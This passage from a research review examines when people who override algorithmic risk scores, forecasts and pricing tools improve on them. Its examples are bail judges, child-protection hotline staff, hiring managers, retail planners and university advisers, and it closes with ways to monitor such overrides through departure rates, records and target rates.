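The researchers also knew roughly what that information was. Judges generally made up their minds by reading a report on the defendant before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained several facts that the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges were much less willing than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing than better judges to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

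In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford to pay, and less to race. Weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

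The better judges may owe part of their success to preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these conditions helped people stay out of trouble, a judge who was no better at choosing whom to release would still see less misconduct among those released. The study classifies each decision only as release or detention, so it cannot separate skill at preventing misconduct from skill at predicting it.

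### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

Another way to deal with missing outcomes is to randomise which cases come with a score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash to go free or can just promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores based on age and criminal record, along with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

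The trial can compare judges who have the score with judges who do not, even though nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved if released without bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. With the score, judges release 700 people without cash bail, of whom 600 behave well and 100 do not. Without the score, they release 680, of whom 590 behave well and 90 do not. The score has therefore led to ten more mistaken releases.

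The other possible mistake is to demand bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. We do not know how many such people there were, but random assignment makes their number, *N*, about the same in both groups. Judges with the score made *N* − 600 of these mistakes and judges without it made *N* − 590, so the score led to ten fewer. The two changes cancel out, so the total number of mistakes is the same.

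In the real trial, which covered 1,891 cases, showing judges the score also did not significantly change how often they made either kind of mistake. The table compares the judges' decisions with the score's recommendation, which the researchers knew in every case, even when the judge did not.

| | Judges without the score | Judges with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
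| No cash bail, although the score recommended it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, although the score did not recommend it | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 24.5 per cent of cases. But judges who had not seen it decided differently from it in 30.1 per cent, so judges would probably have made most of the departing decisions anyway. A departure rate therefore may not show how carefully people review a rule. Where the score recommended bail, judges who had seen the recommendation were also no better at identifying people who would behave well without bail than judges who had not.

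No group in the trial had to follow the score strictly, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate a range of results for doing so. They lacked the necessary outcomes in less than a tenth of cases, those where a judge demanded bail and the score did not recommend it. Following the score strictly would have led to needless bail more often than judges' own decisions did, whether or not they saw the score. If needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that leads to a violent arrest, judges working alone did better than the score. For releases that lead to a missed court date, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below these thresholds, the data did not clearly favour either.

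The trial and the study by Angelova and colleagues tested different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. In Dane County, the score recommended bail in about 36 per cent of cases and judges imposed it in about 25 per cent. Only 5 per cent of cases led to a violent arrest, so a rule that recommends bail more often will recommend it needlessly in many more cases, even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by having the algorithm release as many defendants as the judge did. A score can therefore rank defendants better than judges do while its recommendations are too harsh. If a rule's only fault is a badly placed cut-off, moving the cut-off would be better than relying on judges to depart from the rule.

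The Dane County results are provisional, because they cover only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method. They suggest that decision-makers who are free to depart from a score can do better than if they followed it strictly, but no better than if they had no score at all.

### Hiring against a job test

Employers face the same problem of missing outcomes when a manager passes over the applicant with the better test result. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs. (This Hoffman is an economist, not the parole researcher.) The firms introduced a test of technical skills, personality and reasoning that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it.

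The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the people whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. The test increased the time people stayed by just over 25 per cent, or by about 14 per cent when the researchers counted only jobs that had already ended. Managers therefore hired better with the rating than without it, even though they were free to ignore it.

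To see whether ignoring the ratings helped, the researchers looked at each person a manager hired and counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left without a job. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. Suppose a manager has three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones for two jobs, and hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant counts as two exceptions, because two greens were left without a job. Hiring both yellows would have counted as six, so her exception rate is two sixths, or 33 per cent. This measure differs from a departure rate because one hire can count as several exceptions. The average exception rate was 22 per cent.

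A manager who learns something important in an interview should make exceptions to the rule, and her hires should stay longer as a result. A manager who prefers people with her own hobbies, or overrates her skill as an interviewer, will also make many exceptions, but her hires will be worse. If exceptions came mostly from useful knowledge, managers who made more of them should have better results.

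Managers who made more exceptions had worse results. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between managers) hired people who stayed for about 6 per cent less time. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test. The test raised the time people stayed by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

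Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed the missing outcomes by looking at well-rated applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants hired later stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers hired red applicants first, the greens they had passed over stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12 per cent longer. These results are hard to reconcile with managers having spotted hidden talent in the people they hired first.

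The main weakness is that the researchers saw who was hired but not who had received an offer. If every green applicant turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. For about a quarter of hires, the researchers had data on output per hour, and they found no evidence that exceptions increased it.

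The study does not show that the firms should have banned exceptions. Managers who make many exceptions may start with a few good ones and then make worse ones, so a ban could prevent the good ones too. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a ban could also demoralise managers. They add that managers' private information may be more useful in complex jobs, or when the manager will work with the person hired.

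### When the displayed score was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault in a child protection tool to study how people respond to recommendations that are known to be wrong. The tool was used at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, it used public records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted an especially high risk that the child would have to be removed from home, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

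The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by treating facts in a family's record as zero. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what call workers had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those where the law required an investigation or one was already open.

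Call workers used the tool. Among families whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards. But workers also often departed from the tool's recommendation, even though they needed approval to do so. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault, so they were more likely to depart when the label was wrong.

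Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Of the families investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The comparison of services covers only investigated families, because the county did not learn whether the families it left alone needed help. Except among the highest scores, workers did not clearly notice when a score was too high.

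De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that call workers could still listen to the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be worse at spotting the tool's mistakes, which would fit Recht's concern that people who defer to rules lose their expertise.

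This is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but the test was easier than the one in the bail study. Call workers did well if their decisions were closer to the correctly calculated score than to the faulty one, whereas judges had to improve on a score that was already correct. The same call workers might have made worse decisions than a properly working tool.

### Why people do better in some settings

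In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that departures were frequent but evidence on when they improve decisions was limited. None of the studies above isolates a single cause, although they suggest possible causes.

A call worker who sees a low score on the screen and a long history of earlier reports in the family's file has a concrete reason to doubt the score. A bail judge has no such warning when a forecast is wrong, because a defendant with a 15 per cent risk may look the same whether or not he will later miss court. The fault in Allegheny County was therefore more like Meehl's broken leg than like the ordinary uncertainty of a forecast.

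Extra information helps only people who can judge how much weight to give it. The hiring managers had interviews and résumés that the test did not use, yet those who relied more on their own judgment did worse. All the bail judges received the same kind of report, and some used it well while others were misled by it. An agency therefore cannot justify a departure clause just by showing that its staff know things the rule leaves out.

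Poor feedback may explain why people keep misusing what they know. A bail judge can learn that someone she released was later arrested, but not that someone she detained would have behaved well. This could teach her to be too cautious even if she does not fear blame. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. None of these studies tested whether better feedback would help.

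Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the private characteristics of released defendants who committed misconduct. But information about only these defendants could mislead judges. Suppose 20 of the last 100 people who committed misconduct had no telephone number. A judge might conclude that people without one are risky, even if they also made up 20 per cent of everyone released. She would learn more from comparing the misconduct rates of released people with and without a telephone number, including those who came to court as required.

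An agency can also handle a suspected malfunction separately from a disagreement about risk. If a call worker thinks the tool has missed earlier reports about a family, she should be able to have someone check the data and recalculate the score before she decides whether to depart. This would correct the score for anyone else who uses it, and several similar complaints could reveal a fault that affects other families. Recording the problem only as a departure would leave the faulty score in place and make the rule look less accurate than it is.

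## Checking accuracy in business and universities

A sales forecast is easier to check than a bail decision. If a company keeps both the software's forecast and its planners' revised figure, it can usually tell from the next month's sales which was closer. Companies can also decide at random whether a manager's departure takes effect, much like the lottery suggested above for probation officers.

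### Adjusted sales forecasts

Planners who order stock usually start with a forecast from software and change it if they know of something it leaves out, such as a promotion next month. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a food manufacturer, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners changed 75 per cent of the forecasts on average, and 91 per cent at the food manufacturer. None of the companies kept an effective record of why planners made changes.

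The researchers measured each forecast's error as a percentage of actual sales. With the retailer excluded, the planners' changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. That is a modest improvement for the work involved, since the drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

Large changes usually improved the forecast, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners risked a large change only when they had good information, because senior managers would notice if it went wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing some work. This complicates the case for a narrow clause. Dietvorst's participants accepted a model almost as readily when they could adjust it only slightly as when they had more freedom, but such a limit would have confined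 these planners to their least useful changes.

Downward changes also did much better than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. This happens if, for example, the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They calculate that if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, their changes would have cut the average error by over 20 points.

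That figure probably makes the downward changes look more accurate than they were. A forecast of twice the actual sales has an error of 100 per cent, but a forecast of half has an error of only 50 per cent, so the measure gives more weight to forecasts that are too high. A low forecast can also be self-fulfilling, because a company cannot sell more than it has in stock. Fildes and Goodwin do not think most companies could realistically ban upward changes, and recommend making them with more care and better market information.

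The upward changes made by the retailer's planners raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent, but the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is more than the shops would probably sell. A planner who expects sales of 500 may sensibly write down 550. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the retailer for calling these figures forecasts and never working out how much spare stock it wanted. Before scoring departures as forecasts, an evaluator needs to check whether the people making them were trying to forecast.

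*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the newest analysis, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and is less encouraging about what planners know. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

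Upcoming events that planners know about are the best reason to change a sales forecast, since the software often has no data on something like next month's price cut. But planners can misjudge how much an event will affect sales. In two experiments reported in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters saw the average rise in sales from promotions alongside other information about the promotion. They misinterpreted the other information, and it distracted them from the average. A company might therefore do better to have planners flag the promotion and then add the average rise from earlier ones to the forecast.

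A company can also correct planners' habitual errors afterwards. For example, if their upward changes have been twice as large as they should be, the company can halve the next ones. Fildes and colleagues found that correcting for bias improved the adjusted forecasts.

### New products at a car-parts retailer

Nobody in the forecasting studies withheld the power to depart. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the effect of withholding it. An American car parts retailer used software to flag poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. Its merchants, who choose what the stores stock, could keep a flagged product, and did so more than half the time. For 12 months, some stores followed the merchants' decisions, while a random selection of others removed the products the merchants had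 chosen to keep. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

The merchants' departures reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall. But they raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall effect was negative because the great majority of parts were established or declining products, for which the departures lowered profit.

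The software has little or no sales history for a new part. While a car is under warranty, dealers usually supply its parts and buy them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer learns which parts are selling before an outside retailer does. Merchants told the researchers that they often talked to suppliers about which parts were selling. For a part that had been on sale for years, the software already had a long record, so a conversation was unlikely to add much.

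A retailer can tell in advance which products are new, so it could let merchants depart from the rule only for those, without judging whether each reason was good. This differs from a listed-category departure because the category only allows merchants to use their judgment and does not determine the result.

A second experiment at a spare-parts chain also found that merchants helped most with new products. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the sales forecasts that an algorithm used to manage stock. This raised profit by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software. According to the web appendix, the merchants' changes cut the average squared error of forecasts for new products from 6.0 to 2.4. The error for established products hardly changed, although merchants changed the forecasts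 for about 80 per cent of them. Nearly all the extra profit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before, and the changes slightly reduced profit on some of the low earners.

The appendix also shows why someone with useful private information can still make forecasts worse. Let *e* be the error in the software's forecast and *h* the merchant's change to it. The new error is *e* + *h*, and its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is

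var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2cov(*e*, *h*).

The last term, the covariance, is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if

cov(*e*, *h*) < −½var(*h*).

A merchant's changes must therefore offset the software's errors enough to make up for the variation they add. At the spare-parts chain, the variance of the changes was about 2,361 and their covariance with the software's errors was about −2,065. The covariance was well beyond the threshold of −1,181, so the merchants' changes met this requirement.

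Suppose the software's forecasts are always wrong by 10 units, too high and too low equally often, and a merchant guesses the direction of the error correctly in 60 per cent of cases. If she moves every forecast by 8 units, the error shrinks to 2 when she is right but grows to 18 when she is wrong, and the average squared error rises from 100 to 132. If she moves each forecast by only 2 units, the average squared error falls to 96. She would need to be right more than 70 per cent of the time for the larger move to reduce it. Large changes did well in the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, probably because planners made them only when they were more than 70 per cent sure of the direction.

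Changing a rule's inputs lets a merchant contribute what she knows about demand while the algorithm still calculates the stock. The two experiments do not show that this is better than letting her change the final decision, because neither compared the two powers directly. The first experiment also covered only products that the software had already selected for removal, so merchants could disagree only by keeping them.

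### Managers who change prices

The online fashion retailer Zalando uses an algorithm to set the discount on each product in each country every week. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. They may notice a change in fashion before it shows in the sales data. But they have to choose the same discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm can set a different one for each.

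*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' price cuts for randomly chosen groups of products. The managers did not know about the first experiment. Before it began, the researchers used the company's software to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, and ranked the managers' cuts by the difference. To limit the risk to the business, they tested only the worst-ranked half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The second experiment covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked both good and bad cuts. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had proposed a cut.

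| Price cuts blocked | Effect on price | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half only | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13%, perhaps by chance |
| Second experiment: worse half | +14% | −21% | +11%, perhaps by chance |
| Second experiment: better half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The increase of 237 per cent looks large partly because it started from a small base. At the managers' prices, one part of this group made a loss and the other a profit. The second experiment is a better guide to the clause as a whole. Blocking every departure had no clear effect on profit, because some departures lost money and others earned it. Blocking the better half of the departures reduced profit on those products by about a third.

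Zalando could therefore improve on both a strict rule and unlimited departures by screening the departures with its own software. This works like the supervisor's approval described earlier but takes less effort, and it seems to have picked out bad departures fairly well. That is surprising, because if a manager knows about a trend that the software doesn't account for, the software is likely to undervalue her price cut.

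Huelden and colleagues' explanation is that managers can exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Some of the profitable departures may therefore have been price cuts that the algorithm would have made if its limits had allowed them. If so, Zalando might get part of the benefit by loosening the limits. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, but each experiment lasted only about two weeks, which is too short to show how much of that stock would have been left at the end of the season.

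*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices so that they could use what they knew about local customers. The managers began to do so after two months and tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs, which significantly reduced sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

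Lower revenue does not prove that the managers were wrong, since a shop can sell less at a higher price and still make more profit. In Zalando's first experiment, revenue fell by 60 per cent while profit rose. But in the researchers' later laboratory experiment, people given similar pricing tasks also tended to raise prices, and they did so more when they had to click to see how demand would respond. Practice and immediate feedback reduced this bias. A company could show its managers the expected effect on demand beside every price they want to change.

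How much value managers can add also depends on how good the rule is. Columbia Business School's *dealing data* reports on research into car loans, where local salespeople could negotiate the price. Robert Phillips, one of the researchers, says that their discretion can add a lot of value when a lender sets its starting prices badly, but much less when the lender uses data to set them well.

### Admissions readers and an arbitrary score

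Universities rarely randomize whether admissions officers may depart from a score, and they have no agreed measure of a correct admission. One highly selective American university instead varied the score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to the university in 2022. Beside each application, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the applicant's chance of admission from the university's earlier decisions.

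The researchers built two versions of the score, one trained on a single year of decisions and the other on two years. The versions were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. The version the officers saw was chosen at random. Since neither was clearly better, an admissions process that let this choice affect its decisions would have admitted some people and rejected others for no good reason.

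The score that officers saw had little effect, if any, on admission. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. The experiment rules out an average effect of much more than one percentage point. But because the university admitted so few applicants, an effect of one point would still raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

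This does not show that officers correct a bad score. They may have given the score real weight while discounting small differences, or they may have hardly used it and so gained little from any useful information in it. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which they take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the rates would have risen even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the officers read many of the same facts that the models used, and the models were trained on earlier officers' decisions.

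Both versions were also trained on overlapping sets of past decisions. If the university had long undervalued some kind of applicant, both scores for those applicants would probably have been too low, and comparing them could not show whether officers corrected for this. Officers used the score, which came with no recommended decision, mainly to choose which applications to read early or more closely. It was therefore closer to advice than to the cut-off in the Oregon admissions check or the minimum requirements behind admission by exception.

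### What advisers learn in conversation

At Georgia State University, software flagged students who might be in academic trouble, and advisers decided how to help them. A trial that began in 2016 assigned 520 students to five specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7 per cent higher in the first group. The specially trained advisers had about 150 students each, compared with about 300 for ordinary advisers, so the gain cannot be attributed to their judgment alone. None of the other ten institutions in the trial found a significant benefit.

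*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used advisers' records to test whether the advisers acted on information outside the university's data. The advisers had logged each meeting and which of 20 kinds of help they gave. Suppose two students entered with almost identical school grades, test scores and family finances. An adviser drew up a degree plan with the first but not the second, and only the first then earned high grades. One such pair could easily be a coincidence, but if the same thing happens in many pairs, the advisers' choices are connected to the results in a way the recorded data do not explain.

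To measure this, the researchers matched students into pairs and made many artificial copies of the records. In each copy, they tossed a coin for every pair to decide whether to swap the help that the two students had received. They counted how often help and good results went together. If the advisers' choices had no further connection with the results, the real records should look like one more shuffled copy. If help and good results go together more often in the real records than in 99 per cent of the copies, the connection is probably not luck. They also ran the test in reverse, because advisers may give some kinds of help mainly to students who are about to do badly.

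Five of the 20 kinds of help passed after the researchers allowed for the number of tests:

| Kind of help | Result it went with |
|---|---|
| Drawing up a degree plan | Higher grades |
| Correcting the student's timetable | Lower grades |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Lower grades |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | Lower grades |
| Recommending a timetable | Enrolling again next term |

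These five made up 67 per cent of the advisers' interventions, so the researchers estimate that two thirds were "plausibly" targeted by an expert using outside information.

The researchers stress that passing the test does not prove expertise. To show expertise, an adviser would have to act on outside information, and the action would have to help because it suited that student. The researchers prove that records of actions and results alone can never establish all of this. A kind of help could pass because it benefits everybody, even if advisers hand it out at random. It could also pass because advisers correctly notice who is in trouble, even if what they then do is useless. Students can also produce a pass themselves, since someone who asks for help with next term's timetable probably intends to come back, whatever the adviser recommends.

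The estimate of two thirds is also generous because the researchers matched students mainly on data from when they enrolled. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades could pass the test, even though the university's computers also held those grades. The test can show that a rule built on enrolment data leaves out useful information, but a better rule might be able to include it.

Their notes are more direct evidence that the advisers had private information. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another had no permanent home. A third had missed an appointment because his refund cheque had gone to the wrong bank. The reasons varied so much that adding a few items to the software would have captured only some of them. The health condition comes close to a broken-leg case, since it could rule out an otherwise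 sensible timetable. Nobody tested whether the students did better because of the advisers' arrangements.

Conversation does not always improve decisions, as the hiring managers' interviews showed. The car-parts merchants asked suppliers how well a new part was selling, which the suppliers knew but the software did not yet have data on. An interviewer, by contrast, has to predict for herself how long someone will stay in a job after talking to them for an hour. Someone drafting a departure clause could therefore ask the decision-maker to report what fact she learned and who told her, because a supervisor can check this more easily than her impression of the person.

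## Monitoring departures and revising the rule

A supervisor can check a single stated fact when she approves a departure. To learn whether facts of that kind justify departing, an agency needs records of many cases, including those where the rule was followed.

For every case, the agency should keep the items and total as staff first scored them, the recommendation, the final decision and what happened afterwards. If the computer overwrites the recommended level with the new one, nobody can check later whether the change helped. For each departure, the agency should also record who made it, its direction, the reason, the specific fact behind it, and the race, sex and age of the person assessed. Requests that supervisors refuse are also worth keeping. When a supervisor refuses to raise someone's level, that person stays where the rule put him, and his later conduct is evidence of whether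 the officer had noticed a real risk, though imperfect evidence because supervisors presumably refuse the weakest requests.

Departure rates for individual decision-makers can mislead because each person handles few cases. Suppose every officer in an agency handles 50 cases a year and is equally inclined to depart, in 10 per cent of cases on average. By chance alone, one officer may depart once in a year and another nine times, giving rates of 2 and 18 per cent. An agency should look at several years of cases, or at whole offices, before concluding that somebody departs too much.

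Reasons for departures are most useful when they are specific. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide for agencies that decide whether to lock up arrested children before their hearing, recommends separate boxes for parents who cannot be found, cannot come at once, or refuse to take the child. A single box marked "parents" would not distinguish these cases. If most of these departures happen because staff cannot find the parents, the agency needs to try harder to reach them, and changing the score would not help.

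### Target rates and what they rest on

Several organisations have published target rates for departures. *Objective Prison Classification*, the National Institute of Corrections' guide for US prison agencies, sets a "general standard" that 5 to 15 per cent of custody levels should result from case-by-case departures, about half of them upward and half downward. The guide does not tie this range to any study. It also treats too few departures as a fault, because staff who rarely depart may not be using their professional judgment.

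An even split between upward and downward departures makes sense only if scores are too high as often as they are too low and there is room to move people both ways. In New Mexico, 65 per cent of prisoners score at the lowest level when they arrive, and staff can only move them up. If staff raised five of these 65 in every 100 arrivals, they would have to lower five of the other 35 to achieve an even split, whether or not that many had scored too high.

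For juvenile detention, the Annie E. Casey Foundation suggests a target for departures, such as no more than 15 per cent of the children who qualify for release. It draws on the experience of the places it works with, where formal studies of how children behaved after release were rare. Some developers of probation instruments suggest at most 10 per cent, or 2 to 3 per cent, also as professional advice.

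The Foundation warns that some detention centres routinely understate their departure rate by dividing by all the children police bring in, instead of only those the rule would release, who are the only ones staff could detain against its advice. Suppose police bring in 200 children, 80 of them score low enough for release, and staff detain 20 of the 80. The departure rate is 25 per cent, but a centre that divides by all 200 will report 10 per cent and seem to meet the target. The Foundation also warns that these departures tend to rise gradually where monitoring is weak.

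None of these targets measures how often departures are right. Suppose one office departs from the rule in 4 per cent of cases, and the rule was right in 80 per cent of those. By the formula given earlier, its departures reduce accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Another office departs in 12 per cent of cases, and the rule was right in only 30 per cent of those, so its departures raise accuracy by 4.8 points. Yet only the first office would meet a 10 per cent limit on departures. A target rate is therefore best used to decide which offices to examine more closely.

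A low departure rate may also leave out departures that nobody recorded. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. In Virginia, pretrial officers score defendants before the bail hearing and must justify a formal departure in writing. But many pretrial workers told her they also influenced the result less visibly, through the facts they entered or how they presented the score. One item, for example, is whether the defendant has a job. One officer said he was trained to require 20 hours of work a week and did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the earnings. Another officer might count only formal employment, so the same defendant could get two different scores with no departure recorded.

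### Approvals and refusals at a lender

Lenders offer a useful model because they keep two kinds of departure apart. Most set a cut-off score for loan applications. They call an approval below the cut-off a "low-side override" and a refusal above it a "high-side override". Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications:

| Score | Applications | Departures | Departure rate | Does the lender see repayment? |
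|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 400 | 40 approved | 10% | Yes |
| Above the cut-off | 600 | 30 refused | 5% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | Only for the 40 approvals |

If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, a group of loans makes money as long as fewer than 10 per cent of them default. If two of the 40 borrowers approved below the cut-off default, the lender earns $19,000 on the other 38 and loses $9,000 on those two, so the departures bring in $10,000. If eight default, the departures lose $20,000. The lender will know the result once every borrower has repaid or defaulted, although with only 40 loans the result could be luck.

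The 30 refusals have no such record. They cost the lender $10,000 in lost profit if only one of the applicants would have defaulted, but saved it $30,000 if nine would have. Credit bureau records may show how some of these applicants repaid other lenders, but those who found a loan elsewhere were probably the better risks. The lender could learn more by approving a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

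The combined rate of 7 per cent would not show any of this. It would also stay the same if officers approved 30 more applications below the cut-off and refused 30 fewer above it, although the lender would then take on much more risk. A lender can cap approvals below the cut-off according to the losses it can bear, but a cap that suits a credit-card business may be far too loose for one that lends larger sums.

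A parole board or detention centre can keep its records in the same way. It can usually observe what happens after it releases someone against the rule's advice, so it should check those departures first. But if it checks only those, staff will learn that they can be faulted for a mistaken release but not for a mistaken detention.

### Who takes the blame

Blame can affect how often people depart even when they learn nothing new about the case. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this in about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout this period, court staff scored each defendant and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk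 defendants. A judge could depart by giving a reason, which could be as brief as saying "flight risk" to the court officer by telephone.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the score, which ran from 0 to 24, with high risk starting at 14. For example, a man with another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), an earlier failure to appear in court (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) had 13 points, so the law recommended no money bail. An earlier felony conviction (1) would have raised his score to 14, and the judge would have received no recommendation.

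These two men pose almost the same risk, so Albright compared how judges' treatment of people on either side of the line changed after the law. Decisions without money bail rose by about 40 per cent for people just below the line, relative to those just above. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this may have caused some of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, and concluded that the recommendation alone had raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases. She also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a score that these people were low-risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

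Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge. Lenient mistakes are the only kind that others can see, and after June 2011 a judge who had followed the recommendation could point to the legislature. Her results fit this explanation, but she did not measure how much judges feared blame. Some may simply have thought that they ought to do what the legislature wanted.

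The law still achieved much less than full compliance would have. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent, whereas following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. This is compatible with Albright's larger figure, because many defendants who have to post bail can afford it, so sparing them the payment changes the bail decision but not whether they are released.

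Kentucky's judges were bound to have a high departure rate at first. About 90 per cent of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been deciding against money bail in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching their existing practice would have been 4 instead of 14. The legislature wanted to change what judges did, so their departures mostly reflected the gap between the new policy and their habits. When an agency moves a cut-off, its departure rate will probably change even if its staff judge risk as well as before.

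Public pressure can also lower the departure rate without improving decisions, so a lower rate does not by itself show that the rule is working better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

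### Warning signs

When almost all departures go one way, either the score is wrong in one direction or staff are protecting themselves. Later outcomes can show which explanation is right, using the same comparison of rearrest rates that provided evidence against the federal probation officers' departures.

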